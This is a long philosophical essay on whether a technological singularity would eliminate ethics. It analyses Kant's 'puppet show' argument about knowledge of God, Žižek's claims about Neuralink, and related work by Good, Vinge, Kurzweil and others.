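# Would a technological singularity leave room for ethics? The argument from human finitude and limited knowledge

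## The claim, and the human limits it says ethics needs

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which machines, or humans merged with machines, surpass human intelligence so quickly that nobody can foresee what life will be like afterwards. Most writing about it concerns whether it will happen, how soon, and whether people would survive. A separate question is whether there would still be room for ethics, even if people survived and were healthy and rich.

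Some philosophers have doubted that a technological singularity would leave room for ethics. They argue that moral choice depends on human limits, because people do not know everything, feel temptation, lack things they need, and die. If a singularity removed those limits, they say, it would also remove ethics. The idea has roots in the work of Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, and the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek has applied it to the singularity in an essay for The Philosophical Salon.

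Set out as an argument, it has three steps, where L stands for some human limit:

1. Moral choice requires L.
2. A singularity removes L.
3. So a singularity removes moral choice.

Anyone who accepts steps 1 and 2 has to accept step 3, provided that L is the same limit in both. A writer can defend step 1 by talking about temptation and step 2 by talking about medicine, and the switch is easy to miss if one word, such as "finitude" (the limits of a human life taken together), is used for both.

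Both steps are also stronger than they look. The conclusion follows only if moral choice is impossible without L, not just easier, rarer or less admirable. The singularity must also remove L entirely, because reducing it might not be enough. If moral choice requires only a little ignorance, an agent that has lost most of its ignorance may still have enough. The difference between removing and reducing L matters most when L is limited knowledge, because a superintelligence (an agent far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks) need not have omniscience, which is knowledge of every truth.

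### Five limits

At least five things can stand in for L, and they have little in common beyond being human.

One obvious human limit is ignorance of facts. A doctor who prescribes a drug does not know for certain how the patient will react. On one version of the claim, choosing partly means committing oneself without that knowledge and bearing the consequences.

Ignorance of what is right differs from ignorance of the facts. The same doctor might know the patient's prognosis to the day and still not know whether to tell him when he has said he would rather not hear it, and another blood test will not help her decide. Philosophers disagree about whether a complete enough knowledge of the facts would settle the question.

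Temptation is wanting to do what one knows one should not, as when a clerk alone with an open till wants to take the money. An agent that never felt tempted would leave the money without effort. The argument that ethics needs this limit depends on whether such an agent would be better than the clerk or outside morality altogether.

Many moral questions arise because goods are scarce, such as which of two patients should get the only donated kidney. Rules about property and fair shares seem pointless if everyone can have as much of everything as they want.

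Death and the vulnerability of the body explain why killing is wrong and much of what people admire in courage. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, goes further, arguing that an immortal being could process information forever but could not interpret the world as something that matters, because it would have nothing to preserve or lose. Her argument is about meaning and applies to morality only by extension, though it is hard to see what obligations could amount to for a being to which nothing mattered. It also requires the immortal being to be safe from every kind of loss, whereas an ageless person could still lose a friend or a home.

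Step 2 is easier to believe for some of these limits than for others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives it some support on scarcity and death by arguing that AI that can stand in for human researchers could bring drastically longer healthy lives and enough material abundance to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. But a much longer life still ends, and billionaires still compete for things that only one of them can have. The forecast of less scarcity and later death therefore falls short of what step 2 requires.

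### Four things that "ethics" might mean

The conclusion has an ambiguity of its own. "Moral choice", or the ethical dimension of life, covers four things that a singularity might remove separately:

- Obligation is what a person has to do, morally speaking. Someone who promised to drive a friend to hospital on Tuesday has to turn up on Tuesday.
- Moral worth is the credit an action earns when the agent does it because it is right, and not from fear or hope of reward. A passer-by hands in a wallet because it belongs to somebody.
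- Deliberation is reasoning about what to do, with a view to deciding. A daughter spends a week working out whether her father can go on living alone.
- Responsibility is being answerable for what one has done. A driver who was reading his phone when he hit a cyclist has to answer for it.

Even in ordinary life, obligation, moral worth, deliberation and responsibility don't always occur together. A friend who turns up on Tuesday only because he dreads a quarrel has met his obligation but earned no moral worth. A mother who snatches her child back from the kerb does not deliberate, and nobody thinks less of her for it. The driver may never have decided anything, but he is still responsible.

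So the loss of a limit could end one of the four without ending the others. If temptation disappeared, people might no longer earn credit for resisting it but still be obliged to keep their promises. Someone who says that a singularity would abolish ethics therefore needs to explain which part would end.

### Where the idea of a singularity comes from

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), which opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". Toby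 Ord makes the repetition explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where one AI system creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to Good's mechanism. (He credits John von Neumann with an earlier use of the word, for technological progress in general.) *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he listed four routes to it. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users might together become so, links between people and computers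 might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

Vinge also wrote about ethics, but his view only partly supports the claim. He thought the new era "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". He argued that the old frame presupposes isolated, unchanging minds joined by narrow channels such as speech, whereas he expected minds that could copy parts of themselves, merge, and grow or shrink to suit the problem in hand. This reason is not one of the five limits. If he is right, it bears most directly on responsibility, since it becomes unclear who did what. He still believed that some notions of ethics would apply. His example was a rule he remembered from Good in the 1960s but could not trace: treat your inferiors as you would have your superiors treat you. Such a rule is an obligation that does not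 presuppose ignorance or death.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the human route central in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and updated his view in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the book that Sarosiek reviews. His premise is that each technological advance makes the next one easier, so progress is exponential. He expects AI to reach the human level by 2029 and the singularity to arrive by 2045. By then, on his account, human minds will have begun to merge with machines and gain unlimited memory and wider perception, while microscopic robots repair the body from inside. He regards death as a technical problem. Sarosiek is unpersuaded because many of his earlier predictions did not come true on time, and because joining brains to remote computers would require breakthroughs in neuroscience that nobody has made.

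The difference between Good's picture and Kurzweil's matters a good deal for step 2. Good's ultraintelligent machine is a separate agent, and the people who built it still get tired, feel envy and die unless the machine changes that. In Kurzweil's picture, people themselves change by merging with machines. An argument that a singularity removes human limits is most plausible for such a merger, and it needs extra premises if the singularity only produces a very intelligent machine.

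Researchers in the autumn of 2026 disagree widely about how near an intelligence explosion is. Chan, Winter and 20 co-authors, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, think automated AI research might soon set one off (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), expects one in 2027. The writer Ramez Naam argues that one is not imminent, because AI research has diminishing returns and progress has not yet accelerated (summarized in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*).

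That dispute is about Good's kind of event, in which machines build better machines. None of the forecasts depends on human minds merging with anything, so even if the shortest one were correct, it would not mean that Kurzweil's merger would happen.

### Three subjects

The claim may concern humans who have merged with machines, the superintelligence itself, or unaltered humans who live beside it. Even the best future Vinge could imagine included this last group. He hoped they would be treated benignly, perhaps with the appearance of being masters of "godlike slaves".

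The same argument can succeed for one of these subjects and fail for another. Suppose the limit is death and the part of ethics at stake is moral worth. Someone might hold that running into a burning house to save a child earns special credit because the rescuer might die. Sarosiek reports that Kurzweil compares a mind to a picture file, which is the same picture whatever disk it is stored on. If Kurzweil is right about copies, a merged woman with a copy of her mind stored across town would risk only her body and perhaps a morning's memories by running into the house. If we also grant step 1, her rescue no longer earns that special credit, and the argument succeeds.

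Her unaltered neighbour runs in after her. He has one body and no copy, and the singularity has not reduced his risk. Step 2 is false in his case, so the argument fails even if step 1 is true.

If a superintelligence sends a robot into the same house, step 2 fits badly for another reason. The superintelligence never had a mortal life for the singularity to take away. That leaves only step 1, the question of whether a being that cannot die can earn moral worth. The child can still burn, so anyone capable of having obligations has as strong an obligation to help as before.

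Five limits, four parts of ethics and three subjects combine to give sixty versions of the claim, many of which nobody defends. It is enough to find cases that isolate one limit at a time, then ask whether ethics needs that limit and whether a singularity would remove it.

### The eight cases

1. Kant's puppet show is about a person who could see God and eternity. The limit is ignorance of facts, in this case facts beyond all possible human experience.
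2. Žižek's wired brain carries Kant's warning over to people whose minds are joined to machines. The limit is again ignorance, now along with the rest of human finitude.
3. Kant's holy will, a will that necessarily wants what is right, tests temptation, as does the God Machine, an imagined device that stops people from forming gravely immoral intentions.
4. The all-knowing agent knows every fact, including what it is going to do. The limit is ignorance of one's own future acts, which deliberation may require.
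5. The pinball machine tests step 2 for ignorance of facts: how much a superintelligence would still be unable to know.
6. The archangel of the British philosopher R. M. Hare has complete information and no human weaknesses. The limit is ignorance of what is right.
7. The golden age of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, is a world where nature supplies everything in plenty. It tests scarcity, and an extension of it tests death.
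8. The adviser who always knows better leaves its human listener unaltered. The limits are ignorance of facts and of what is right, for a person who could get rid of either by asking.

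## Kant's puppet show: a person who could see God and eternity

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant considers what people would be like if they knew for certain that God exists and that the soul never dies (volume 5, pages 146–148 of the Academy edition). He thinks they would behave impeccably but that their good behaviour would have no moral worth. The passage makes little sense without the theory of knowledge he set out in an earlier book.

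### What Kant thought nobody could know

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787), Kant asked how people can know anything about experiences they haven't had yet. People are sure, for instance, that whatever happens next week will have a cause. Observation can't supply that certainty, because it covers only the cases somebody has observed. He answered that the human mind supplies it by arranging whatever the senses deliver in space and time and connecting events as causes and effects, so anything a person experiences will fit that arrangement.

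If space, time and causation belong to the human way of experiencing things, then people know things only as they appear under those conditions. Nobody can find out what things are like apart from them, or what Kant calls "things in themselves". Better instruments don't help, because a stronger telescope only shows more objects in space, which is more knowledge of appearances.

God and the immortal soul are not objects in space. Shaul (2024), in *Kant on the 'Wise Adaptation' of Our Cognitive Faculties*, describes the ways of knowing about them that Kant rules out. We can't perceive them with our senses, and the traditional proofs produce only an illusion of knowledge. A mind that grasped such things directly, without senses, could know them, but Kant denies that humans have that power.

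Kant wrote in the preface to the revised edition that he "had to deny knowledge in order to make room for faith". He meant a limited faith, based on the demands of morality. He held that people are morally obliged to pursue the "highest good", which is perfect virtue together with happiness in proportion to it. If they ought to pursue it, it must be possible. Yet nature does not ensure that good people are happy, and no one becomes perfectly virtuous in a human lifetime. So a person who takes morality seriously is justified in assuming a God who matches happiness to virtue, and a soul that lasts long enough to improve. This practical faith, as Kant calls it, adds nothing to what anyone knows, and he admits that it may waver even in good people.

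The limits on knowledge also make room for freedom, as Shaul notes. If the world that science describes were all there is, every human act would be an effect of earlier causes. Because Kant restricts science to appearances, he can hold that the same person, considered as she is in herself, acts freely. This room for freedom requires only that reality extends beyond nature as science knows it. It leaves open whether knowing about the rest would be good, but Kant argues in the puppet-show passage that it would be a disaster.

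### The argument, step by step

Kant starts from the complaint that morality sets people an enormous goal, but nature has given them minds too weak to learn whether God and immortality, the conditions for reaching it, are real. In this, he says, nature seems like a stepmother who has provided too little. He then asks what would follow if nature had given people minds able to learn this.

Suppose a woman borrowed money from a neighbour who has since died, and his heirs know nothing about the loan. She wants to keep the money but knows that she should pay it back. If she pays because she owes it, her action has moral worth. Now suppose she has the knowledge Kant describes.

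1. She knows for certain that God exists and that her soul will not die. She therefore knows that God will reward or punish her for what she does about the money.
2. She wants to be happy, like everyone else, and no sum of money makes up for what God could do to her. Fear and hope give her reason enough to pay.
3. Self-interest and duty now point the same way, so she has no struggle with herself over the money.
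4. Reason gains strength only in such struggles, when a person pictures the dignity of the moral law to herself in order to resist a desire. She has no occasion to do that, so her reason stays weak.
5. She pays from fear. A few people in her position would pay from hope, and nobody would pay from duty.
6. An action has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty. Her payment has none, and neither does anything else that anyone does.

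Kant says that if people could see God and eternity, their conduct would become a mechanism, like a puppet show in which every figure makes the right gestures but "there would be no life in the figures". Because their actions would have no moral worth, people could not become worthy of happiness, so the knowledge they wanted as a help towards the highest good would put it out of reach. He concludes that the wisdom to which people owe their existence deserves as much admiration for what it has denied them as for what it has given.

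Commentators disagree about what Kant is trying to prove. In a 2009 article, Eric Watkins reads Kant as concluding that people lack knowledge of God. Shaul objects that Kant treats this lack of knowledge as a premise and concludes that it suits human minds to their moral task. The dispute matters less for whether ethics needs ignorance, because both readings rely on something close to steps 1 to 6.

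Moral worth is the only one of the four parts of ethics that clearly disappears in Kant's passage. The woman still owes the money, and she may still have to work out which of the heirs should get it. The word "mechanism" suggests that she has lost her responsibility as well, but Kant says that people would avoid wrongdoing, and a person who avoids something out of fear could usually have done it.

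### Two conditions that are easy to miss

The knowledge that would turn a person into a puppet is knowledge of a judge and what he will do. Kant says reason could never reach it, even with the greatest possible knowledge of nature. So a person who had mastered all of physics and medicine would be no closer to being a puppet than a farmer in Kant's day. Shaul corrects Watkins on this point too, since Watkins describes the imagined person as knowing "everything".

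Some ordinary facts concern penalties. If the heirs' lawyer finds a receipt for the loan, the woman has a new reason to pay that has nothing to do with duty. But a court punishes only some wrongs, and often fails to discover even those. Kant's judge sees everything, including her motives, and his verdict affects her happiness forever.

Shaul reports that Watkins doubts step 1 of the argument, because someone could conceivably learn that the universe has an ultimate ground without learning that it judges anyone. Shaul thinks Kant could answer that this would be knowledge of only a part of God. Shaul himself adds that anyone who knew that God rewards and punishes justly would also know that God's will is perfectly good, and this might inspire respect for morality instead of fear. Kant doesn't discuss that possibility in the passage.

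The other condition, which Kant states twice, is that human nature otherwise stays as it is. People's desires "always have the first word" and demand satisfaction before people consider the moral law. The knowledge does its damage by making those desires favour good behaviour. If a being had the same knowledge but quite different desires, or none that could conflict with duty, steps 2 to 5 would no longer follow. Kant does not regard a holy will, which nothing could tempt, as a puppet, although it would do what is right just as reliably. Anyone applying the passage to a singularity has to show that both conditions would still hold.

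### Whether a person could know the penalty and still act from duty

One objection to the psychology in step 2 is that people often do things they know or believe will have terrible consequences. Smokers know that cigarettes are harmful, and many people who believe in hell still cheat on their taxes. Kant can reply that he is supposing something much stronger than belief, since God and eternity would stand "unceasingly before our eyes", with the certainty of sight. Elsewhere in the book he imagines a man who claims that he can't resist his lust when the opportunity arises. Kant thinks the man would obviously resist if he were going to be hanged immediately afterwards on a gallows outside the house.

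Jens Timmermann, another Kant scholar, defends the step in a similar way. On his reading, Kant thinks a person's concern for her happiness as a whole would outweigh any particular desire once the stakes were infinite. Shaul accepts this as an interpretation of Kant but allows for doubt that people really work like that. The doubt seems reasonable. A gallows outside the door threatens a man within the hour, whereas the judgement of the dead may be decades away, and people are bad at weighing distant consequences even when they are certain of them.

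Kant may not need that claim, however. Paytas argues in *Of Providence and Puppet Shows* that Kant's central point is that people who knew God could no longer see obedience to the moral law as a real sacrifice of their own interests. On this version, the woman might still be tempted. She might even keep the money, as a man might spend the rent on drink. But if she pays, she knows that she loses nothing in the end. This is more believable than a world without wrongdoing, and it preserves Kant's concern with motive.

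Step 5 is harder to defend on either version. Someone can know about a penalty without acting because of it. A father who feeds his baby probably knows that neglect is a crime, but he may do it without thinking about the police. If detection became certain and the sentence much longer, he would have a stronger reason to be afraid, but it isn't clear why he would start feeding the baby out of fear.

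Shaul reports that Watkins bases this objection on Kant's own views. Kant himself says that children first behave well because they hope for treats and fear punishment, and later learn to do what is right because it is right. In the book's section on moral education, directly after the puppet show, he allows teachers to begin with a pupil's own advantage and calls such methods "leading-strings", the straps that once held up toddlers learning to walk. If hope and fear don't stop a child from learning to act from duty, they need not stop an adult who can see God. Watkins adds that for Kant a person is always free to act from duty, whatever she wants and however strongly she wants it, even when her desires agree with duty.

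Paytas and Timmermann reply that people have to discover this freedom, and that they discover it only when duty and desire conflict. Their evidence is the second half of Kant's gallows story, in which a prince orders the man to give false testimony against an innocent person or be hanged. The man can't say for sure that he would refuse, but he has to admit that he could. He would never have learned this about himself if the prince had threatened to hang him for lying. If God were visible, every threat would support duty in this way, so nobody would find out that they could do their duty without a threat.

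The reply has some force, but an example Kant gives a few pages after the puppet show counts against it. He describes telling a boy of about ten the story of an honest man. Powerful people offer the man gifts and high rank to join them in slandering Anne Boleyn, the wife whom Henry VIII had accused. Then his friends drop him, his relatives threaten to disinherit him, the prince threatens his life, and his own starving family begs him to give in. He refuses throughout. The boy's approval grows into admiration, then amazement, and finally a wish to be such a man himself. The boy hasn't faced any of this, yet the story is enough to awaken the motive of duty in him. Shaul asks why people who knew God could not awaken that motive in themselves by imagining such a case.

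Perhaps they could, though they would have to imagine more than the boy does. Kant says the story works because it removes everything a person might count as part of his happiness. An audience that could see God would know the honest man will be rewarded, so they would have to imagine a world without a visible judge and then admire someone in it. People imagine stranger things when they read novels. Paytas and Timmermann can still reply that a story means nothing to someone who has never felt any conflict between duty and desire. Shaul calls that reply uncertain at best, because Kant often writes as if merely thinking of the moral law were enough to awaken respect for it.

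The argument is even weaker for someone who has already learned to act from duty. Suppose the woman with the debt has always paid what she owed because she owed it, and first sees God at fifty. Step 4 doesn't apply to her, since her reason has had decades of practice. Paytas considers a similar case and suggests that respect for morality may need new conflicts to sustain it. That may be true, but then the argument is only that people can lose a skill through disuse, which could take years and might not happen to everyone.

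A further difficulty comes from what God is supposed to reward. Timmermann points out that people who knew God's judgement would presumably know that only actions done from duty make them worthy of happiness. The woman would then know that paying from fear would not earn her the reward, so she would probably try to pay from duty. Shaul answers for Kant that acting from duty in order to collect the reward is just acting for the reward. That is true at first, but people sometimes take something up for a bad reason and come to care about it for its own sake, as a boy who joins a choir to impress a girl may end up loving the music.

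Shaul doesn't decide whether Kant's argument succeeds, but lists the step from knowledge to undeveloped reason among the most vulnerable. From the text, that step looks like a prediction about what creatures like us would probably do, since Kant asks what would happen "in all probability". The argument from human limits needs the stronger claim that moral choice is impossible without the limit, and a prediction that is right about most people doesn't establish this. If one person in a million could see God and still pay her debts because she owed them, ignorance would help moral worth but wouldn't be a condition of it.

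### An experiment on control

Economists have tested something similar to this prediction. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Kosfeld and Falk (2006) had people play a game in pairs. One player, the agent, started with 120 points and could give any number of them to the other, the principal, who started with none. The principal received two points for each point the agent gave up. Before the agent decided, the principal could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. A selfish agent gives nothing when free and exactly the minimum when not, so a principal facing a selfish agent always gets more by imposing the minimum.

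Most agents were not like that, and most of them gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. With a minimum of 10 points, the average gift was about 17.5, compared with 23 when the principal set no minimum. A minimum of 5 reduced the average more, from about 25 to about 12. With a minimum of 20, the two averages were nearly equal, because the extra points agents were forced to give roughly made up for those lost to reduced goodwill. When Kosfeld and Falk asked agents how they felt about the minimum, most of those who had given less said they took it as a sign of distrust.

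Later experiments have found the same effect, though it was much smaller in some repetitions of the game. In one variant, it disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. How people respond to control seems to depend on who imposes it and on what they think it implies about them.

This gives Kant some support, because it suggests that an outside guarantee of decent behaviour can weaken people's willingness to behave decently, which a simple theory of incentives would not predict. But it supports only a tendency, since with a minimum of 10 and an average of 17.5, some agents still gave more than they had to. The resentment also came from agents whose principal could have trusted them and chose not to, and people who had lived in plain sight of God since birth would not have experienced such a choice. The game also measures how much people give, not why. An agent who gives 23 points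 because generosity feels pleasant acts from inclination in Kant's sense, and that act has no more moral worth than giving from fear.

### Why God might stay hidden

Philosophers of religion later took up Kant's argument. Elbert (2021), in *God and the Problem of Blameless Moral Ignorance*, summarises J. L. Schellenberg's argument that a loving God would want a relationship with everyone who is capable of one and willing to have it. Some people would like to believe in God and can't, so Schellenberg concludes that there is no such God. To resist this conclusion, believers need a reason for God to stay hidden, and the puppet show seems to offer one.

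The British philosopher John Hick held that people need "epistemic distance" from God, meaning that they have to live in a world they could understand as if God did not exist. He thought that if God's presence were obvious, people would have no real independence and their faith could not be a free response. The American philosopher Michael Murray explained the point in terms of coercion. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint hasn't freely made a gift. How strongly a threat coerces someone depends on how bad the threatened harm is, how certain and close it seems, and how reckless the person is. Eternal punishment is as bad as harm can get, so Murray thinks God would have to leave people less than certain of it for them to choose freely between right and wrong.

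Schellenberg replies that good evidence for God need not overwhelm anyone. A person can be sure of a distant punishment and still be tempted by what is in front of her, so she could have enough evidence to believe in God and still have a real choice. This seems a fair answer to Murray, who worries about the freedom to do wrong. It is less effective against Kant as Paytas reads him, since a woman who is tempted to keep the money but knows that paying is better for her in the long run still has no chance to give anything up for the sake of duty. Watkins's objection works better against that version, because he denies that she needs to give anything up to act from duty.

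These explanations all concern ignorance of God, but Elbert asks about ignorance of what is right. A perfectly moral God would want people to act morally, and nobody can do so deliberately without knowing what morality requires. So such a God would make sure that anyone who sincerely tried could learn at least the most important duties. But sincere people have got them wrong. Augustine, Aquinas, Luther, Calvin, Locke and Voltaire all thought slavery was sometimes permissible, while Diderot and Samuel Johnson opposed it. Elbert finds it implausible that everyone on the mistaken side was lazy or dishonest, and concludes that a perfectly moral God does not exist.

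Elbert argues that the usual explanations for God's hiddenness don't help here. A person with an infallible conscience would be as free as anyone to ignore it. Nor would she find it harder to develop a good character, since she would have to know what a good character is before she could try to acquire one. A believer might reply that progress from moral ignorance to moral knowledge is valuable in itself. Elbert accepts that this progress is good but sees no reason to think that starting from ignorance is better than starting from knowledge, especially when other people, such as slaves, suffer for the learner's mistakes.

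Another reply is that God may allow the ignorance for reasons humans can't guess. Elbert answers that if some good were great enough to justify slavery, slavery would not be wrong. This answer is too quick. A teacher can have a good reason to let a pupil make a mistake, and it is still a mistake. Likewise, whatever justified God in leaving a slave-owner ignorant would not have to justify the slave-owner. The conclusion about God is therefore open to dispute, but the point about freedom doesn't depend on it. People who know what they ought to do are still free not to do it, or to do it for its own sake.

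Kant would agree. He thinks ordinary people already recognise pure morality as easily as they tell their right hand from their left, and that only philosophers make it doubtful. That is surely too optimistic, as the history of slavery suggests, but this view means that his case for ignorance does not extend to ignorance of what is right. The woman with the debt knew that she owed the money before she knew anything about God, and in Kant's view that knowledge made it possible for her to pay it for the right reason.

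## Žižek's wired brain: Kant's warning applied to the singularity

Kant believed that what he described in his puppet show could never happen, but Slavoj Žižek asks whether engineers might now bring it about. His main example is Neuralink, the company that the entrepreneur Elon Musk and eight others founded to develop implants linking brains to computers. *The digital police state* (Žižek, 2019) describes two stages. An implant first connects a person's brain to a machine, so that she can make things happen by thinking about them. Later it connects her brain to other people's, and they share her experiences directly.

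Musk calls the second stage "consensual telepathy". People would exchange concepts without putting them into words, and they could save an experience and send it to a friend. Žižek imagines this extended to everyone, creating a shared space of awareness in which minds are no longer separate. He calls this the singularity, a word he takes from Kurzweil. His arguments mostly concern people who have merged with machines and with one another, so they don't apply directly to a superintelligence that remains a separate agent, or to people who never have an implant.

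The implants of 2026 do much less. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Subject*, a talk he gave in Munich in May, Žižek quotes a press report that Neuralink would start high-volume production that year and fully automate the surgery. The device is for people with conditions such as spinal cord injuries. Its first patient has used it to move a cursor, play video games, browse the internet and post on social media. It connects one brain to a computer and doesn't let anyone else share the patient's thoughts.

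The writer William Benzon (2020), in *Has Žižek lost his mind or is he just lost in space?*, doubts that the second stage makes sense. He argues that the brain has no port through which another person's thoughts could arrive marked as somebody else's. Neurons communicate by electrical pulses, which are all alike, so a pulse from another brain would be indistinguishable from one that began in the same brain. Benzon has no idea what linking millions of neurons across two heads would be like, but he suggests it might cause massive confusion.

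His objection proves less than he thinks. Pulses from the eye and the ear are also alike, yet people rarely mistake a sight for a sound, because the brain can tell them apart by where they arrive and in what pattern. A person might learn to recognise a friend's signals in a similar way. If she didn't, her confusion would matter morally, because she might feel a sudden urge to hit someone and not know whose urge it was.

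### Genesis and the murky choice

Žižek comes to ethics through the story of Adam and Eve. God forbids them to eat from the tree of the knowledge of good and evil and warns that they will die if they do, but the serpent tells Eve that eating from it will make them like God. In his essay for The Philosophical Salon, Žižek follows the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel in noting that the serpent is right about this, since God later confirms it. Žižek asks how the same act can give the first humans something divine and also condemn them to hard labour, pain and death.

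He looks for an answer in *Elon Musk wants to put chips in our brains*, an essay that the Harvard literary scholar Stephen Greenblatt wrote for The Guardian in December 2018. Greenblatt responds to Musk's claim that humans must take artificial intelligence into their heads or end up like the last mountain gorillas, living in a few protected zones. Greenblatt sees a huge difference between implants that repair an injured spine and a chip that enhances intelligence, which he thinks would alter human nature itself.

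Greenblatt says ancient commentators kept asking why God had not locked the tree away, or at least made sure that Adam and Eve understood what would follow. Nearly all the early interpreters thought God wanted to leave Adam and Eve free to choose. If they could have calculated every consequence, they might have avoided the disaster, but "at the cost of their humanity".

This treats two ways God could have helped as if they were the same. A father who snatches a knife from a toddler takes the choice away. If he explains to an older child what the knife can do, the child can still pick it up. Full foresight would have been like the explanation. Eve would have had a better reason to leave the fruit alone, but she could still have eaten it. Respect for her freedom may explain why God didn't stop her, but not why he told her so little.

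Žižek adds what he calls the standard explanation, that choosing would be easy if people had perfect knowledge of their situation. Moral choices are hard because people have to decide in "a murky situation" and carry the full burden of the decision. There is some truth in this. The daughter who spends a week working out whether her father can go on living alone would have an easier week if she knew whether he was going to fall.

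But some choices are hard even when nothing about them is unclear. In Kant's gallows story, a prince orders a man to give false testimony and threatens to execute him if he refuses. The man knows that he ought to refuse and that he will die if he does, and more information would not make his choice easier. So Kant gives little support to the view that moral choice requires a lack of clarity.

Genesis also fits that view poorly. Adam and Eve don't know the consequences of eating the fruit, but they don't know good and evil either, and Greenblatt asks how they could have grasped the moral significance of eating it beforehand. On this reading, moral life begins only once they have moral knowledge. So although the story may suggest that ignorance of the facts is part of being human, it gives little support to the idea that ethics needs ignorance of what is right.

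Žižek isn't satisfied with the standard explanation either. He says it doesn't solve the main puzzle of why morality should require ignorance at all, and that only Kant gave a consistent answer.

### Whether the singularity would stage the puppet show

Žižek quotes Kant's passage about people who could see God and eternity. He says that direct access to things in themselves would deprive them of "spontaneity", Kant's word for a person's power to begin an action herself. They would become automata or, in today's terms, "thinking machines". He then asks whether this isn't exactly what the singularity is supposed to achieve. He leaves it as a question, but goes on to describe Neuralink as a real prospect of overcoming human finitude.

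Kant makes a weaker claim than Žižek, who turns a point about motives into one about freedom. When the woman repays her dead neighbour's loan from fear of God, her payment has no moral worth, but she still decides to make it. Even Kant's point about motives applies to a wired brain only if the conditions of his thought experiment still hold, and there are at least three reasons to doubt that they would.

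An implant would supply the wrong kind of knowledge. Suppose the woman's implant gave her every scientific paper and the memories of everyone in her street. For Kant, this would still be knowledge of appearances, because even somebody else's experience, sent straight into her brain, would be a human experience.

Žižek's best answer is that he doesn't accept Kant's picture of a separate reality behind appearances. In *A Hegelian Reading of the New Science of Consciousness* (2025), he agrees with Hegel that people draw the line in their own thinking between the world as it appears and the world as it is. A technology that changed how people think might therefore move the line without giving anyone access to a separate reality. He had described something like this in *The Two Ends of Philosophy* (2021), an essay for the journal Philosophy World Democracy, where he says that once a person's thinking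 interacts directly with a machine, that thinking becomes one more object in reality and is no longer "our" inner thought.

In this version, the dangerous knowledge is self-knowledge. Žižek's 2025 paper gives a reason to fear it. He holds that a person can be aware of herself only if there is something she knows without knowing that she knows it. He compares her to the heroine of a crime novel who is in danger because of something she knows, though she has no idea what it is.

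Kant would not have agreed that moral agents need to be opaque to themselves or to anyone else. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* he says that if we had deep enough insight into a man's mind and circumstances, we could predict his conduct as certainly as an eclipse and still maintain that he was free. Žižek states his claim as a premise and doesn't argue for it from Kant. His example of the heroine gives the claim little support, since in most such novels she works out what she knows by the last chapter and is no less conscious afterwards. Perhaps people always have some further knowledge they are unaware of, but in that case an implant might not get rid of it.

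Another difficulty is that nothing in Musk's plans corresponds to Kant's divine judge, and Žižek thinks that God would disappear. In *The post-human desert* (2023), a column in The Jordan Times, he writes that the experience of God has meaning only for beings who are finite and mortal, and that if people acquired seemingly supernatural powers, "gods" as they had known them would disappear. The fear that moves the puppets in Kant's warning would presumably disappear too.

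He can reply that a human or digital controller might take the judge's place. Musk says that nobody will be able to read your thoughts unless you will it, just as your mouth doesn't talk unless you will it to. Žižek doesn't believe him. An implant reads brain processes that people aren't aware of, so he sees no reason to think they would know whether they were plugged in. They might still feel like individuals and not know that somebody was steering them. He thinks this has already begun without implants. In *U raljama apokalipse, AI-ja i vlastitog cinizma*, written in Serbian, he says that algorithms know people better than they know themselves and impose "free" decisions on them. He compares people to the cartoon cat that walks off a cliff and falls only when it looks down.

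Žižek's argument against Musk is too quick. A person isn't aware of the nerves that move her arm, but she notices when someone else lifts it. Small nudges would be harder to detect, especially if they agreed with what she was already inclined to do, so his worry still deserves an answer. Suppose whoever runs the implant makes the woman repay the loan, and she thinks it was her own idea. Her payment has no moral worth, and it isn't clear that she is responsible for it either, which makes her loss greater than the one Kant described.

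But knowledge didn't cause that loss. Kant's puppet can see the power she obeys, whereas the woman with the implant doesn't know it exists, and finding out might be her first step towards resisting it. If ethics is in danger here, it is because of a limit on what she knows, so her case can't support an argument that ethics depends on such limits.

In his 2026 writing, Žižek describes the controller differently. He says in his Munich talk that people experience AI as a motherly authority that orders them to enjoy themselves, and that they obey by always going on to the next website. In *In the Court of the AI King*, Žižek (2026) compares the AI agent that dominates someone to Satan, who smiles while he does his worst. These may be good descriptions of life online. But Kant's judge corrupts people's motives by rewarding what duty requires, and a smiling Satan would not care whether they paid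 their debts.

The last doubt about applying Kant's warning to the singularity is that Kant assumed human nature would otherwise stay as it is. Žižek quotes the clause in which Kant states this assumption but doesn't discuss it, even though he expects the singularity to change human nature profoundly. He complains that Kurzweil imagines people who have merged with one another and still act like free, responsible individuals. If Žižek is right that this is an illusion, Kant's prediction no longer applies, because a mind that had dissolved into a collective might not be afraid of anything.

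The television series *Pluribus*, which Žižek discusses in his Munich talk, illustrates the difference. A virus from space turns all but thirteen people into a peaceful hive mind whose members may not kill, coerce or lie. They are half-starved because the rule against killing covers every living thing. Žižek calls them slaves. They make the right gestures as reliably as Kant's figures do, but because the virus has changed them, not because they have been shown God. Kant's puppet show comparison leaves open whether such beings can be moral.

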